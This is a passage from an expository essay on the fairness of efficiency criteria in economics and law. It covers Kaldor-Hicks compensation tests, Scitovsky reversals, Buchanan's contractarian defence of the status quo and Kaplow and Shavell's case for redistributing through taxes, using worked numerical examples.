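Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, asked why anyone should want a rule that maximises wealth measured by what people would pay. He imagined Derek, a poor, sick man who would sell a favourite book for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya, who is rich, would pay $3 for it in case he wants to read it one day. If an official takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, society's wealth goes up by $1. Dworkin denied that this makes society better off in any respect, even one that other considerations could outweigh. A defender can reply that a $1 gain usually comes with some real benefit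 to somebody. That may be true over thousands of policies, but wealth is then only a rough sign of benefit, and least reliable when one side is much richer than the other.

Even so, efficiency does not always favour the wealthy. Kaldor's own example, the repeal of the Corn Laws, went against the landlords. In the workshop example, Kaldor's test also protects Ben's right against a neighbour with nine times as much money. *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018) distinguishes efficient policies that tend to benefit rich and poor equally from those that tend to give more to the rich. Any policy that gives a scarce thing to whoever would pay most for it is likely to favour the rich, but a policy that lowers the price of bread need not.

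### How the test can approve a change and its reversal

With more than one good, Kaldor's test can also contradict itself, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky discovered in 1941.

Suppose Ann and Ben have only bread and wine, and can use their land in two ways. State A gives Ann two loaves and Ben one bottle. State B gives Ann one loaf and Ben two bottles. Ann thinks a bottle is worth two loaves, and Ben thinks a loaf is worth two bottles. The table measures Ann's position in loaves and Ben's in bottles, so it does not compare their wellbeing.

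| | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 loaves | 1 bottle | 2 | 1 |
| State B | 1 loaf | 2 bottles | 1 | 2 |
| B, if Ben compensates Ann | 1 loaf, ¾ bottle | 1¼ bottles | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| A, if Ann compensates Ben | 1¼ loaves | 1 bottle, ¾ loaf | 1.25 | 2.5 |

A move from A to B benefits Ben and harms Ann. He could give her three quarters of a bottle and both would be better off than in A, so the move passes. The move back to A benefits Ann and harms Ben, but it also passes, because she could give him three quarters of a loaf and both would be better off than in B. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law reports that Scitovsky called such a pair of verdicts an "absurd result".

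His remedy was a double test, which a change passes only if it passes Kaldor's test and the move back fails it. This amounts to passing both Kaldor's test and Hicks's. Neither the move from A to B nor the move back passes the double test, so A and B are left unranked and the contradiction disappears.

The double test still depends on who gets what. Suppose Ann and Ben start in A and move to a version of B in which Ann takes both bottles and the loaf. That move passes the test because B's goods could be divided so that both were better off than in A, for example by giving Ann the bottles and Ben the loaf, while no division of A's goods would make Ann as well off as she is with all of B's. So the original B fails the double test and a version that leaves Ben with nothing passes it, although the goods are the same.

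In 1950 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter condition to deal with this. He considered every combination of wellbeing that a society could reach by redistributing its goods, and called the outer edge of these combinations the utility frontier. Under this condition, a new state is better only if its whole frontier lies outside the old one, so that it could give everybody more than any division of the old state's goods would. Neither state in the bread and wine example meets this condition, because which one offers more depends on whom one wants to benefit. If Ann had everything, she would score 4 in A and 5 in B, and if Ben had everything, he would score 5 in A and 4 in B.

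Samuelson concluded that a rise in national income, measured as the value at constant prices of everything a society consumes, does not show that the society's utility frontier has moved outwards.

His condition is also limited because it concerns only what a society could do with its goods. The project that takes Ann and Ben from (90, 10) to (110, 5) satisfies it even though Ben loses half of what he has, because for every division of 100 units, some division of 115 gives both of them more.

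*Why the Kaldor-Hicks criterion can be non-transitive* illustrates another weakness of the double test with a diagram of four states in which B beats A, C beats B and D beats C, but D does not beat A. An official who compared each proposal only with the present state could move from A to D in three approved steps, but would have rejected a single reform from A to D.

Lozada found that when the total amount of every good is fixed, a change passes Kaldor's test exactly when the starting division is not Pareto optimal, regardless of the new division. It passes Hicks's test exactly when the new division is Pareto optimal, regardless of the starting one. So no change from a Pareto optimal division such as (90, 10) would pass Kaldor's test, while both the transfer to (60, 40) and the transfer back would pass Hicks's test in the version Lozada uses.

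When the total stock of goods grows, a change can pass Kaldor's test even if it makes everyone worse off. Suppose Ann has two bottles and Ben has two loaves, which gives each a score of 4. They then produce one more loaf, but Ann ends up with all three loaves and Ben with both bottles, so their scores fall to 3 and 2. The change passes because they could swap, which would give Ann her two bottles back and Ben one more loaf than he started with.

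### Does it matter whether one counts in money?

Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor–Hicks efficiency–equity analysis*, argues that the test has a more basic problem than special cases like Scitovsky's. Economists who use the test divide a fair exchange into a part that raises society's wealth, which they recommend as efficient, and a part that only moves wealth around, which they leave to politics. Ellerman thinks that which part appears to raise wealth depends on the unit they measure it in.

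In his example, taken from a textbook, Mary has an apple that is worth 50 cents to her and a dollar to John, who buys it for 75 cents. Measured in money, moving the apple raises total wealth by 50 cents, and the payment changes nothing because Mary gains the 75 cents that John loses. Measured in apples, moving the apple changes nothing because John gains the one apple that Mary loses. But the payment raises the total by three quarters of an apple, because 75 cents is worth three quarters of an apple to John and one and a half apples to Mary. An economist counting in apples could recommend the payment alone and treat whether John gets the apple as a question of fairness.

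The bread and wine example has the same feature. If we measure the move from A to B in bottles, Ben gains one and Ann loses half, so B looks better. If we measure it in loaves, Ben gains half and Ann loses one, so A looks better.

The choice of unit also affects whether redistribution raises the total. The bicycle from earlier is worth about 9 units of money to Ann and about 1 to Ben. If one unit of money moves from Ann to Ben, she loses the equivalent of about a ninth of a bicycle and he gains the equivalent of about a whole one. A transfer from rich to poor therefore raises the total a great deal when one counts in bicycles, though it can never do so when one counts in money. In a later paper, Lozada (2022) warns that counting in goods does not solve the problem, since it leads to inconsistent rankings much like those that arise with money.

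Ellerman's objection is weak for small changes in things that people buy in shops. If Ann and Ben both buy apples at 60 cents, each will buy until one more apple is worth about 60 cents to them, so it makes no difference whether gains and losses are counted in apples or in money. The objection is much stronger for things that nobody can buy freely at a common price, such as clean air, safety or a legal right. Governments most need a test for these things, because markets do not settle who gets them.

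Ellerman concludes that economists should recommend only the whole exchange, in which John gets the apple and Mary gets the money. That exchange is a Pareto improvement whatever unit is used to measure it. But limiting recommendations this way brings back the original difficulty, that few policies are Pareto improvements.

### Are reversals rare?

Just and colleagues reply that critics have made too much of Scitovsky's discovery. Lawyers and philosophers have used it to argue for abandoning cost-benefit analysis, but Just and colleagues try to show that reversals rarely occur in practice.

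They start with an example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman that closely resembles the one with bread and wine. Both of its states are wasteful because people hold goods they would rather swap. If Ann and Ben swapped first, they would have a bottle and two loaves between them in A, or two bottles and a loaf in B, with Ann holding the wine in both. Neither state would then pass the test against the other, so the reversal would disappear. It also disappears if the winners actually compensate the losers. And if bargaining is too costly for Ann and Ben to swap bread for wine, it may also be too costly for them to compensate each other.

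They then prove more generally that, when a society's production possibilities are fixed, a reversal requires at least one person's willingness to pay to exceed their willingness to accept. That happens only with an inferior good, which people buy less of as they get richer. For most goods, willingness to accept is the larger amount, as with Ben's quiet night. When new technology changes what a society can produce, a reversal also requires that the new methods yield less of some combination of goods than the old ones did. Most inventions and public works don't meet this condition, because they only add to what the society can produce.

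The proof measures compensation in the same good in both directions. In the bread and wine example, Ben compensates in wine and Ann in bread, which is why a reversal occurs even though neither good is inferior. This hardly matters for cost-benefit analysis, which measures everything in money. But the consistency then comes partly from settling on a single unit, the step Ellerman questions.

Adding up gains and losses in money can mislead when a policy changes prices. In 1974 the economist Robin Boadway compared two efficient ways of sharing the same goods. He added up what the winners would pay and subtracted what the losers would accept, and the result was positive both for the move from one to the other and for the move back. The winners could not really have compensated the losers in either case, because the total amount of goods had not grown. The results were positive because he calculated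 each person's amount as if market prices would stay the same while compensation took place. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes this kind of inconsistency as "the rule, not the exception" when prices change and people switch between goods. The error is probably small for a new bridge but could be large for a trade agreement or a tax reform, which can alter prices throughout an economy.

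For most ordinary projects, then, Just and colleagues are probably right that reversals are no reason to give up the test. But their argument does not help with the workshop. They rule out reversals by assuming that people would demand at least as much money to give something up as they would pay to get it. When the gap between those two amounts is wide, neither transfer passes the test, and the right stays with whoever has it.

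Just and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot rank some states, but they consider this a minor fault because no objective criterion can rank distributions of income. However, a judge still has to decide whether Ann's workshop may run at night, even when the test cannot rank the two outcomes.

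## The defence that reform must start from existing agreement

Contractarians hold that political arrangements get their authority from people's agreement, so they think Ann and Ben, not a judge, should settle whether her workshop may run at night. An economist may suggest a bargain, but it counts as an improvement only if both accept it. On this view, Ann has a veto whether or not she deserves her 90 units, because nobody has the standing to overrule either of them.

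### Wicksell on consent to taxes

The modern version of this idea began in 1896, when Wicksell proposed that a parliament vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and adopt the package only if support was nearly unanimous. His reason, quoted by DBx (2017) in *Quotation of the Day 2232*, was that it would be a "blatant injustice" to make people pay for something that does nothing for them or even harms them.

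Suppose a street lamp costs 6 units and is worth 8 to Ann and 2 to Ben. If they split the cost equally, Ben pays 3 for something worth 2 to him, so he refuses. If Ann pays 5 and Ben pays 1, both gain. Here the veto protects Ben, the poorer of the two, from paying an equal share for something that mostly benefits Ann.

Wicksell was on the political left and did not mean his rule to protect whatever people happen to own. He thought near-unanimity gave just results only if the distribution of property was already just, as Brennan (2012) explains in *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent*. Someone who believes that Ann stole 40 of her units can accept Wicksell's rule for street lamps and still want the 40 units returned first.

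Brennan also points out that the rule protects people from losses in politics that they must accept in markets. Anyone may open a hamburger stand next to yours and cut your profits, or invent something that makes your skills worthless, without your consent. Under Wicksell's rule, then, Ben could lose his job to a new machine without being able to object, while a tax on Ann to support him would need her agreement.

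### Unanimity about the rules

Buchanan and Tullock required unanimous consent to the constitution rather than to each law. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, they considered which voting rule people would choose if they did not know which side of future votes they would be on. If a rule requires few people to agree, others can easily outvote you and impose losses on you. If it requires many to agree, bargaining takes longer and uses more resources. A rational person would choose the rule that minimises the sum of these losses and the resources spent on bargaining.

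The following figures, for one resident of a town of 100 people, are invented to show how this works.

| Votes needed | Expected loss from other people's decisions | Expected cost of bargaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 75 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

If reaching unanimity takes everyone too much time and effort, everyone will agree to a three-quarters voting rule, knowing that they will sometimes lose under it. A law that harms a minority can still rest on unanimous consent, because the minority agreed to the rule that produced it. Buchanan and Tullock regarded majority rule as one practical expedient among many, which people accept because full agreement is too hard to reach.

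The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) answers part of the charge that contractarians would let one rich person block everything. It says Buchanan did not argue that every individual, or a small privileged group, should have a veto on political action. Brennan thinks the theory leaves room for a welfare state that redistributes a good deal from rich to poor, though Buchanan and Tullock wanted stricter voting rules for decisions that affect people's rights. He adds that the theory might equally allow redistribution from poor to rich if the rich were the majority.

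However, the argument depends on people being uncertain about their future interests. Ann knows she has 90 units. If she expects to stay rich, she can predict that she will lose most votes on redistribution, so she has reason to reject any constitution that allows them. Buchanan thought people choosing rules meant to last a long time would be uncertain enough to choose fairly. That is more plausible for rules about criminal trials than for rules about taxing wealth. He and Tullock admitted, in a passage Meadowcroft (2023) quotes in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, that their analysis had little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion.

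### Why the winners must actually pay

Buchanan and Tullock wrote that the unanimity test is identical to the compensation test, if compensation means the payment needed to get people to agree. Kaldor had left politicians to decide whether the winners should compensate the losers, but Buchanan insisted that they do so, for two reasons that Munger and Vanberg (2021) set out in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*.

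One reason is that outsiders do not know what other people want. An economist may believe that 12 units would be enough to compensate Ann for the reform that takes her and Ben to (80, 50). But this is a guess, and the way to test it is to offer her 12 units and see whether she accepts. The other, more fundamental reason is that Buchanan thought preferences come into being only when people choose, so until Ann chooses, she has no preference for the economist to guess.

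Vanberg (2026) writes in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose* that Buchanan's work rests on the moral premise that individuals are the ultimate sovereigns in how their society is organised. Buchanan therefore treats agreement as the only test of whether everyone gains and as what makes an arrangement legitimate.

Requiring payment avoids some of the worst results of compensation tests. Amartya could not get Derek's book without giving him at least the $2 he wants for it. But it also makes ending a privilege expensive. Boettke, in *Peter Boettke's second comment on Brennan et al*, says that reformers must offer privileged groups the present value of all the income they expect to lose and convince them that the payment will arrive. If a monopoly licence earns its holder 5 units a year indefinitely, and the interest rate is 5%, buying it back costs 100 units. The holder stays as rich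 as before, and the public gains only from ending whatever waste the monopoly caused.

### "No other place from which to start"

Buchanan accepted that requiring unanimity makes the status quo hard to change, but replied that "there is no other place from which to start" (quoted in Meadowcroft). He said that starting there implied neither approval nor disapproval of the present distribution.

In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan asked people who want to impose a better distribution who would impose it and where they would get the right. This is probably the strongest part of his case. A government with the power to take back the units Ann stole could also take Ben's last 10. Buchanan wrote that we should evaluate existing rights as if people had agreed to them, whatever their history, even if governments and individuals had broken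 past agreements many times.

Buchanan thought the distribution could still change. Suppose two people living in anarchy would end up with 10 and 2 units, after the costs of fighting and defence. They agree to disarm, which saves each of them 5 units, leaving them with 15 and 7. Years later, the richer one comes to believe that a return to anarchy would leave them with 6 each. His 15 units then look insecure, because the other person has much less to fear from a fight. He may therefore agree to a new division of 13 and 9 in exchange for greater security. Buchanan thought similar calculations partly explain why the heirs of wealthy families often seem so interested in justice.

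In this example, the poorer person gets two more units because he has become more dangerous. If Ben is too weak to threaten anyone, Ann has no such reason to give him more. Buchanan conceded that people who control the government may feel safe enough to refuse any change, and that a sufficiently determined government can enforce almost any set of rights. He warned that this invites disorder or revolution. That risk gives those in control a reason to be prudent, but it does little to help Ben in the meantime.

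### Buchanan and Samuels on the cedar trees

The economist Warren Samuels thought Buchanan's approach ignored choices that governments cannot avoid. Their dispute, which Petach recounts in *Whose State and Whose Economy?*, began with a 1928 US Supreme Court case, *Miller v. Schoene*. Cedar rust is a fungus that lives on red cedar trees without harming them and then attacks apple trees. A 1914 Virginia law let a state official have cedars near an orchard destroyed without compensating the cedars' owners. The owners sued and lost. The Court reasoned that doing nothing would have been just as much a choice, because it would have let the orchards suffer serious damage.

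Samuels concluded that a unanimity rule cannot guide a government when neither action nor inaction has everyone's consent. Buchanan replied in 1972 that the two groups might have reached a bargain, and that the law failed the unanimity test because the cedar owners got nothing. He also warned that people have no incentive to negotiate if the state may redefine their rights at any time.

Everyone might have consented if the apple growers had paid for the cedars, but such a payment assumes that the cedar owners had a right to keep trees that infected their neighbours' orchards. As with Ann's workshop, somebody has to decide who holds the right before the bargaining starts.

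The two men continued the argument in letters they published in 1975. Samuels objected that the unanimity rule lets privileged people withhold their consent, "cementing their mortgage upon the future", while they can go on harming others through the market without anyone's agreement. He also thought that shrinking the government would not remove coercion, because it would increase the power of large private owners. Buchanan asked "who are you and I to impose our private values" as standards for social change. He wanted every person's values to count equally and considered this the democratic position. But Ben's values count too, and, as Rae argued, keeping the present distribution because people don't all agree to change it overrides them.

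### Unequal treatment of alternatives and of people

Munger and Vanberg argue that critics who complain that the status quo is privileged confuse two different things. Suppose five people vote on a reform that needs a two-thirds majority, which here means four votes. If three want the reform and two oppose it, the status quo remains. It also remains if everyone changes sides, so that two want the reform and three oppose it. The rule treats the two alternatives unequally, because the status quo can win with two supporters while the reform needs four.

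The rule still treats the five people equally, in that each has one vote and the result does not depend on who casts which vote. Similarly, unanimity gives Ann and Ben one veto each.

Critics can reply that equal vetoes may be worth very different amounts. Munger and Vanberg quote the political scientist Anthony McGann, who argued that a rule protecting the status quo in effect favours the voters who like it best. Ann's veto protects nine times as much as Ben's. Still, the distinction shows that the bias comes from Ann and Ben's unequal holdings, not from how the rule counts their votes.

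Munger and Vanberg also challenge critics to say how they would judge whether the status quo, or a change to it, is legitimate. Critics need a "measuring stick" that does not depend on agreement, and one that everybody accepts is hard to find. A follower of Pigou would ask which distribution produces the most welfare, while Rothbard would ask whether people acquired their property by force. These standards would often justify taking different things from different people, and a government that could choose between them would probably choose the one that suited its supporters.

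This is a good reason to be wary of broad powers to redistribute, but a weaker reason to keep the present distribution, because contractarians also need some standard for treating that distribution as the default. Critics only need a standard that is reliable in the clearest cases, such as slavery, even if it doesn't settle every case.

### Would abolition need the slaveowners' consent?

Buchanan called slavery self-evidently unfair and did not defend it, but he wanted his theory to cover every institution, however oppressive. As Meadowcroft explains, he therefore described slavery as if it were an agreement between two very unequal people, in which the weaker accepts enslavement to avoid death. In his theory, that agreement gives the master rights, and reform needs the consent of everyone whose rights it would change. Meadowcroft concludes that abolition would therefore need the consent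 of slaveowners.

The philosopher David Gauthier observed that slaves would walk away if their masters took off the chains and dismissed the guards. Buchanan replied that we can call someone coerced only by comparison with a feasible alternative, and that independent life was not feasible for the slave while the master was there. But the master himself made it unfeasible. On Buchanan's reasoning, the more thoroughly a master prevents escape, the weaker the case for calling him coercive.

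A contractarian might answer that reformers should buy the slaveowners out. When Britain legislated for abolition in 1833, it compensated the slaveowners but not the people they had enslaved. Meadowcroft accepts that paying the owners arguably avoided a conflict like the American Civil War, but he still finds the payments morally troubling. They treated owning people as a right worth buying, and they remain a source of inherited wealth in Britain today.

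The British case also supports unanimity less than it might seem to, because Parliament passed a law without waiting for every slaveowner to accept the price. If each owner had held a veto, owners could have demanded more or refused altogether, and people would have remained enslaved during the bargaining. One can therefore favour paying powerful opponents to avoid a war without believing that reform requires their consent.

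### A right of exit

Meadowcroft's remedy is to add a right of exit, which would let people leave an arrangement they find intolerable without anyone's permission. An arrangement is consensual if people would stay when free to leave. Slavery clearly fails this test, so a government could free slaves without their masters' consent, but the right would not let it rewrite other agreements.

Meadowcroft argues that Buchanan could have accepted this without bringing in outside values. Buchanan believed that people can imagine a better life and choose to become different, and that they create rights in their everyday dealings, even without formal law. A thief who takes a wallet in Central Park, for example, is coercing its owner because everyone, including the thief, recognises whose wallet it is.

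This derivation is doubtful. People's ability to choose a different life does not by itself show that others must let them. The wallet example relies on shared recognition of ownership, and in a slave society many free people recognised the slaveowner's claim. If the slaves' refusal to recognise that claim defeats it, Ben's refusal to recognise Ann's claim to her 90 units might defeat hers too. It would be simpler to defend the right of exit as a moral limit on what people may enforce. But Meadowcroft would then be relying on a standard that does not depend on agreement, which would show that the theory needs one.

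A right of exit also does little about unequal holdings. People who leave a plantation may own no land, and may have to return to work there on the planter's terms. Ben can leave with his 10 units, while Ann can leave with her 90, perhaps to escape a tax. Meadowcroft does not settle whether people who leave have a right to enter anywhere else. Without a right of entry, exit is most useful to the people other communities want to attract, who are often rich.

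### Unreasonable holdouts

Requiring unanimity can also block changes that would benefit everyone. Suppose a road crosses the land of ten owners and would produce a surplus of 30 units after covering their losses. Each owner knows the road needs their consent and holds out for an extra 5 units. Together they demand 50, so nobody builds the road, even though an extra 2 units each would have left them all better off. Poor owners can hold out as well as rich ones, although the rich can usually afford to wait longer.

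Buchanan and Tullock accepted majority voting for ordinary decisions partly to avoid such costs. Buchanan went further in a 1959 article. Meadowcroft reports that Buchanan allowed reformers to override "anti-social" or unreasonable individuals, even on constitutional questions, when they opposed a change that would benefit everyone. Buchanan thought such people were easy to identify. Slaveowners would not count as such people, because abolition would take away rights they held.

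This exception seems to require the kind of judgment that Buchanan wanted to avoid. A landowner who refuses an extra 2 units may be bluffing, or may love the field too much for the payment to make up for losing it. A reformer who calls the refusal unreasonable has to know that the payment exceeds the loss, and Buchanan had insisted on actual consent because outsiders do not know this.

The exception is even harder to reconcile with his view that preferences exist only in choices. If that is right, a landowner who turns down the offer does not prefer it, and nobody can say that he would have been better off accepting it. The exception fits better with the weaker claim that outsiders are often mistaken about what people want. Then a reformer might sometimes have enough evidence to override a refusal. Doing so still does not require comparing one person's welfare with another's, as Pigou did.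 But an observer's opinion can then sometimes count for more than the person's own answer, so consent is no longer the only test.

### Is the status quo a neutral starting point?

Boettke defends Buchanan by saying that Buchanan gave the status quo no normative weight and used it only for analysis. Samuels disagreed. Petach reports his view that the unanimity rule was one normative standard among many and that choosing it, like choosing any other, required a value judgment.

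Samuels seems to be right about this. Every reform, including a revolution, starts from the present. Ann is protected only by the further claim that people who would lose by a reform may refuse it. Agreement to a change also does not show that people accept the starting point. If Ben agrees to growth that takes them from (90, 10) to (95, 12), he shows that he prefers 12 units to 10, but not that he accepts being left with 10 if he says no.

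Munger and Vanberg mention a milder reading of Buchanan, on which unanimous agreement is sufficient but not always necessary for a change to be legitimate. An economist would then look for bargains that everyone could accept and would not judge other changes. This reading comes close to the Pareto principle, and it avoids the problem of slavery because it does not forbid abolition against the owners' wishes. But it does not forbid the transfer to (60, 40) either. In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan wrote that a government that changes people's legitimate rights without their agreement violates the constitutional contract. That position is much closer to the Pareto requirement, and it needs a defence of the rights people start with.

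### Paying states to sign a climate treaty

A more practical argument for starting from existing interests does not depend on whether existing rights are legitimate. No world government can force a country to sign a treaty. The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach argued in *Climate Change Justice* (2010) that a climate treaty must therefore leave every state better off, in its own judgement, than it would be without one. They called this International Paretianism and presented it as a condition for getting a treaty, rather than as a principle of justice. They supported helping poor countries but doubted that a climate treaty was the best way to do so.

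The philosopher John Broome made a related proposal, "efficiency without sacrifice". Greenhouse gas emissions do more harm than the emitters gain from them, so cutting emissions creates a surplus that could in principle be shared so that nobody is worse off. People alive today could cut emissions and make up for the cost by consuming more and investing less in other things for the future. Later generations would inherit fewer buildings and machines but a better climate, and would be better off overall. Broome thought it would be better still if today's emitters made a sacrifice, but he offered this proposal because politicians had failed to persuade them to.

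Suppose Ann's emissions earn her 4 units and cost Ben 7, and while she emits, she has 90 units and he has 10. If she stops without being paid, she will have 86 and he will have 17. Under Posner and Weisbach's condition, Ben has to give her at least 4 units for her to agree. If he gives her 5, she ends up with 91 and he ends up with 12. Both are better off than before, but Ben, who is poorer, has paid Ann to stop harming him.

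Many people find this unjust, and Broome agreed. It reverses the usual principle that polluters should pay for the damage they do. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has compared such arrangements to extortion. They may also reward threats, because a country that can credibly plan to emit more can ask for more in return for stopping.

Posner and Weisbach can answer that a fairer treaty helps nobody if the largest emitters refuse to sign it. This reply is strong when their refusal is certain, but what a state will accept can change. Trade penalties can make refusal more costly, and voters who care about fairness can change what their government counts as a good result. Even if Ann will not agree without payment, feasibility only requires Ben to cover her loss of 4 units, plus perhaps a little more to persuade her. It does not justify giving her any more of the surplus.

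## The defence that growth and redistribution should be kept apart

Paying every loser before a reform goes ahead is slow and often expensive. Many economists would rather approve any policy that enlarges the total and use taxes and benefits to distribute it. On this view, a compensation test does not entrench Ann's lead, because a government can always reduce it by other means.

Suppose a government wants to help Ben. It could make the transfer from (90, 10) to (60, 40). Or it could approve the project, which takes them to (110, 5), and then tax Ann 50 units and give them to Ben. That leaves them at (60, 55), where Ann has as much as under the transfer and Ben has 15 units more. So even someone who cares only about Ben should want the project, as long as the tax follows, since the project alone leaves Ben with 5 units instead of 10.

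Hicks defended the separation on practical grounds. *A Foundation for Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Zerbe, 2023) quotes his argument that measures promoting efficiency would get a fair chance only if they were "freed from distributive complication as much as possible". He also hoped that the losses would largely take care of themselves.

### Do gains and losses even out?

Someone who loses from one policy may gain from the next. In *The Rehabilitation of Consumers' Surplus* (1941), Hicks argued that if a community made every change that passed the compensation test, and no others, almost everyone would very probably be better off after enough time.

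Suppose each new policy gives one person 3 units and takes 1 from the other, and a coin toss decides who gains. Ben loses from any single policy half the time, but after 20 policies he is worse off than when he started only if he has won fewer than 5 tosses, which has a probability of about 0.6%. On average Ann and Ben each gain 20 units, which takes them from (90, 10) to (110, 30) without anyone paying compensation and leaves the gap between them at 80.

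These results depend on the coin being fair. If Ben wins only one toss in five, he loses 0.2 units per policy on average while Ann gains 2.2, even though every policy passes the compensation test. His chance of being behind after 20 policies is about 63%, and over 50 policies he would on average lose all 10 of his units.

Zerbe (2020), in *The Consent Justification for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, defends cost-benefit analysis on the ground that there is "a tendency toward actual compensation" when governments use it consistently. An earlier paper, Zerbe and Scott's *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, tried to measure that tendency by simulating sets of up to 100 public projects, each worth more than it cost. A lottery assigned each project's benefits, and people paid for it in the proportions in which Americans pay federal income tax. After about 20 projects, roughly 90% of people had received more than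 they had paid. Adding projects did not raise that figure, because the top tenth of the population paid about 70% of the costs and rarely won enough to cover them. When everyone paid the same amount, most simulations ended with no losers.

The result held up well against bad forecasting. Even with a 40% chance that a project would cost more than it was worth, 78% of people came out ahead on average. Correlated luck weakened it more. Zerbe and Scott modelled this by letting each win raise a person's odds in the next lottery and each loss lower them. At least nine people in ten came out ahead in 91% of the simulations when these adjustments were below 10%, but in only 60% when they could be anywhere up to 30%. They concluded that with stronger correlation, one can no longer assume that the projects are likely to make everyone better off.

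They do not expect real projects to be independent, citing political patronage and the capture of government agencies. They also warn of a downward spiral in which costs that fall on poor people reduce what they can offer to pay for the next project, making that project less likely to serve them.

The simulation also leaves out the losses that people fight hardest over, such as losing a job or a home, because its only cost is tax, which falls mostly on the rich. If a plant closure costs a steelworker $200,000 in future earnings and other policies bring him $1,000 a year, he would need 200 years to make up the loss.

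Zerbe would drop the compensation test and judge cost-benefit analysis by its results over many projects. His version starts from legal rights, so a thief's gain from stolen goods counts for nothing, and a theft by a rich thief no longer passes. But anything the law recognises as Ann's counts in full, however she got it. Zerbe also wants analysts to include what people would pay for a fairer distribution. Ben's wish for a fairer distribution then counts only up to what he can afford, unless the analyst corrects for his poverty.

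### Taxes against redistributive legal rules

If losses don't even out, somebody has to redistribute on purpose. Judges could do it by making legal rules favour the poor, or a legislature could do it through taxes. Kennedy thought both methods cause the same kinds of waste, so only evidence could show which was better. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argued that taxes are better in principle.

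An income tax discourages work because people keep less of each extra dollar. A legal rule that costs people more as they earn more discourages work in the same way. If high earners pay a 30% tax and a legal rule takes another 1% of their income, they give up 31 cents of each extra dollar, as they would under a 31% tax. But the legal rule also distorts the activity it regulates, which the tax does not. This is the double distortion argument.

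Their main example is about accidents. Under an efficient rule, injurers pay for the harm they do, and accidents cost each person $1,000 a year on average, counting precautions, injuries and damages. If courts instead charge rich injurers more than the harm and poor injurers less, the rich take too much care and the poor too little. A person's yearly accident costs then rise steadily with income, from $500 for someone who earns nothing to $2,000 for someone earning $100,000. People also pay a 20% income tax on earnings above $10,000, and those who earn less than that receive 20% of the difference.

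The table compares this arrangement with the efficient rule and a slightly steeper tax. A minus sign means that the person receives money.

| Income | Tax, redistributive rule | Accident costs | Tax, efficient rule | Accident costs | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$2,000 | $500 | −$2,500 | $1,000 | −$1,500 |
| $50,000 | $8,000 | $1,250 | $8,250 | $1,000 | $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

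The redistributive rule takes 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, so if the government instead raises the tax rate from 20% to 21.5%, everyone bears the same total as before and has the same reason to work. If incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, the new tax brings in $250 more per person, which is the amount that badly chosen precautions wasted under the rule. The government can give everyone that $250, making both rich and poor better off than they were under the redistributive rule.

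Kaplow and Shavell make the same point about yachts. A rule that forces yacht owners to take excessive care wastes money on precautions, discourages yachting, and discourages the rich from working. A special tax on yachts avoids the wasted precautions, and an income tax also avoids discouraging yachting.

Kaplow and Shavell allow some exceptions. For example, a rule that made leisure less attractive could offset part of the tax's effect on work. Choi, in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, cites the legal scholar Christine Jolls, who argued that redistribution through legal rules may discourage work less than taxation does, because people may notice it less. If nobody notices the 1.5 cents, turning it into a visible tax could make people work less. Kaplow and Shavell reply that people who misjudge the hidden cost might as easily guess too high as too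 low.

A larger difficulty is that the proof shows only that a better tax exists. If courts adopt the efficient rule and the legislature leaves the tax alone, the person with no income loses $500 and the person who earns $100,000 gains $1,000. Like Kaldor's winners, the government could compensate the person who loses but does not have to.

Kaplow and Shavell discuss this only briefly. They decline to say what courts should do when a legislature redistributes too little, and they doubt that courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing. Their doubt is a fair warning to judges, since legislators can overturn rules they dislike, but it does not help the person who has lost $500.

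Their argument also leaves out what people deserve. If Ann stole 40 units from Ben, a court that makes her return them is enforcing his claim to those particular units. The argument gives no reason for the court to leave the matter to the tax office.

### A park for the rich neighbourhood

In *Is Efficiency Biased?*, the legal scholar Zachary Liscow asks what happens if governments do not adjust taxes to offset the unequal effects of efficient policies. In his example, a city can build neighbourhood parks for $1 million each. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for one, while residents of a poor neighbourhood would pay $500,000, even though both groups would gain the same wellbeing. An efficient city builds only the rich neighbourhood's park.

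Someone who wants to keep growth and redistribution apart can reasonably answer that if the city wants to help the poor neighbourhood, it should give the residents $600,000 in cash. They would prefer that to a park worth $500,000 to them, and the city would save $400,000. But if the only alternative to the park is nothing, the residents would prefer the park.

Liscow assumes that the effects of a policy on rich and poor "stick", meaning that a policy that hurts the poor does not lead to higher transfers to them. He calls this plausible and says that whether it is true remains an open empirical question. Under that assumption, he separates efficient policies by what happens as people get richer:

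- A policy is neutral if getting richer does not change what a person receives. Two laundromat owners who each lose $1 of profit to a factory's smoke would both pay $1 to stop it, even if one is far richer.
- It is rich-biased if richer people receive more, as with the parks.
- It is poor-biased if richer people receive less. Bus routes may be an example, but such policies are rare because poor people seldom offer more than rich people for anything.

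Hicks's hope is reasonable for neutral policies, which are like tosses of a fair coin, so their gains and losses may well even out. Rich-biased policies are like tosses that Ann usually wins, and adopting more of them makes things worse for Ben. Liscow would therefore accept efficient policies only if they are neutral or if the poor receive compensation.

Choi replies that we have to count who pays. In 2017 the average American taxpayer in the bottom half of the income distribution paid about $694 in federal income tax, while the average taxpayer in the top tenth paid about $132,168, 190 times as much. A new national park might benefit the rich more, but probably not 190 times more, so the park could redistribute from rich to poor once taxes are included.

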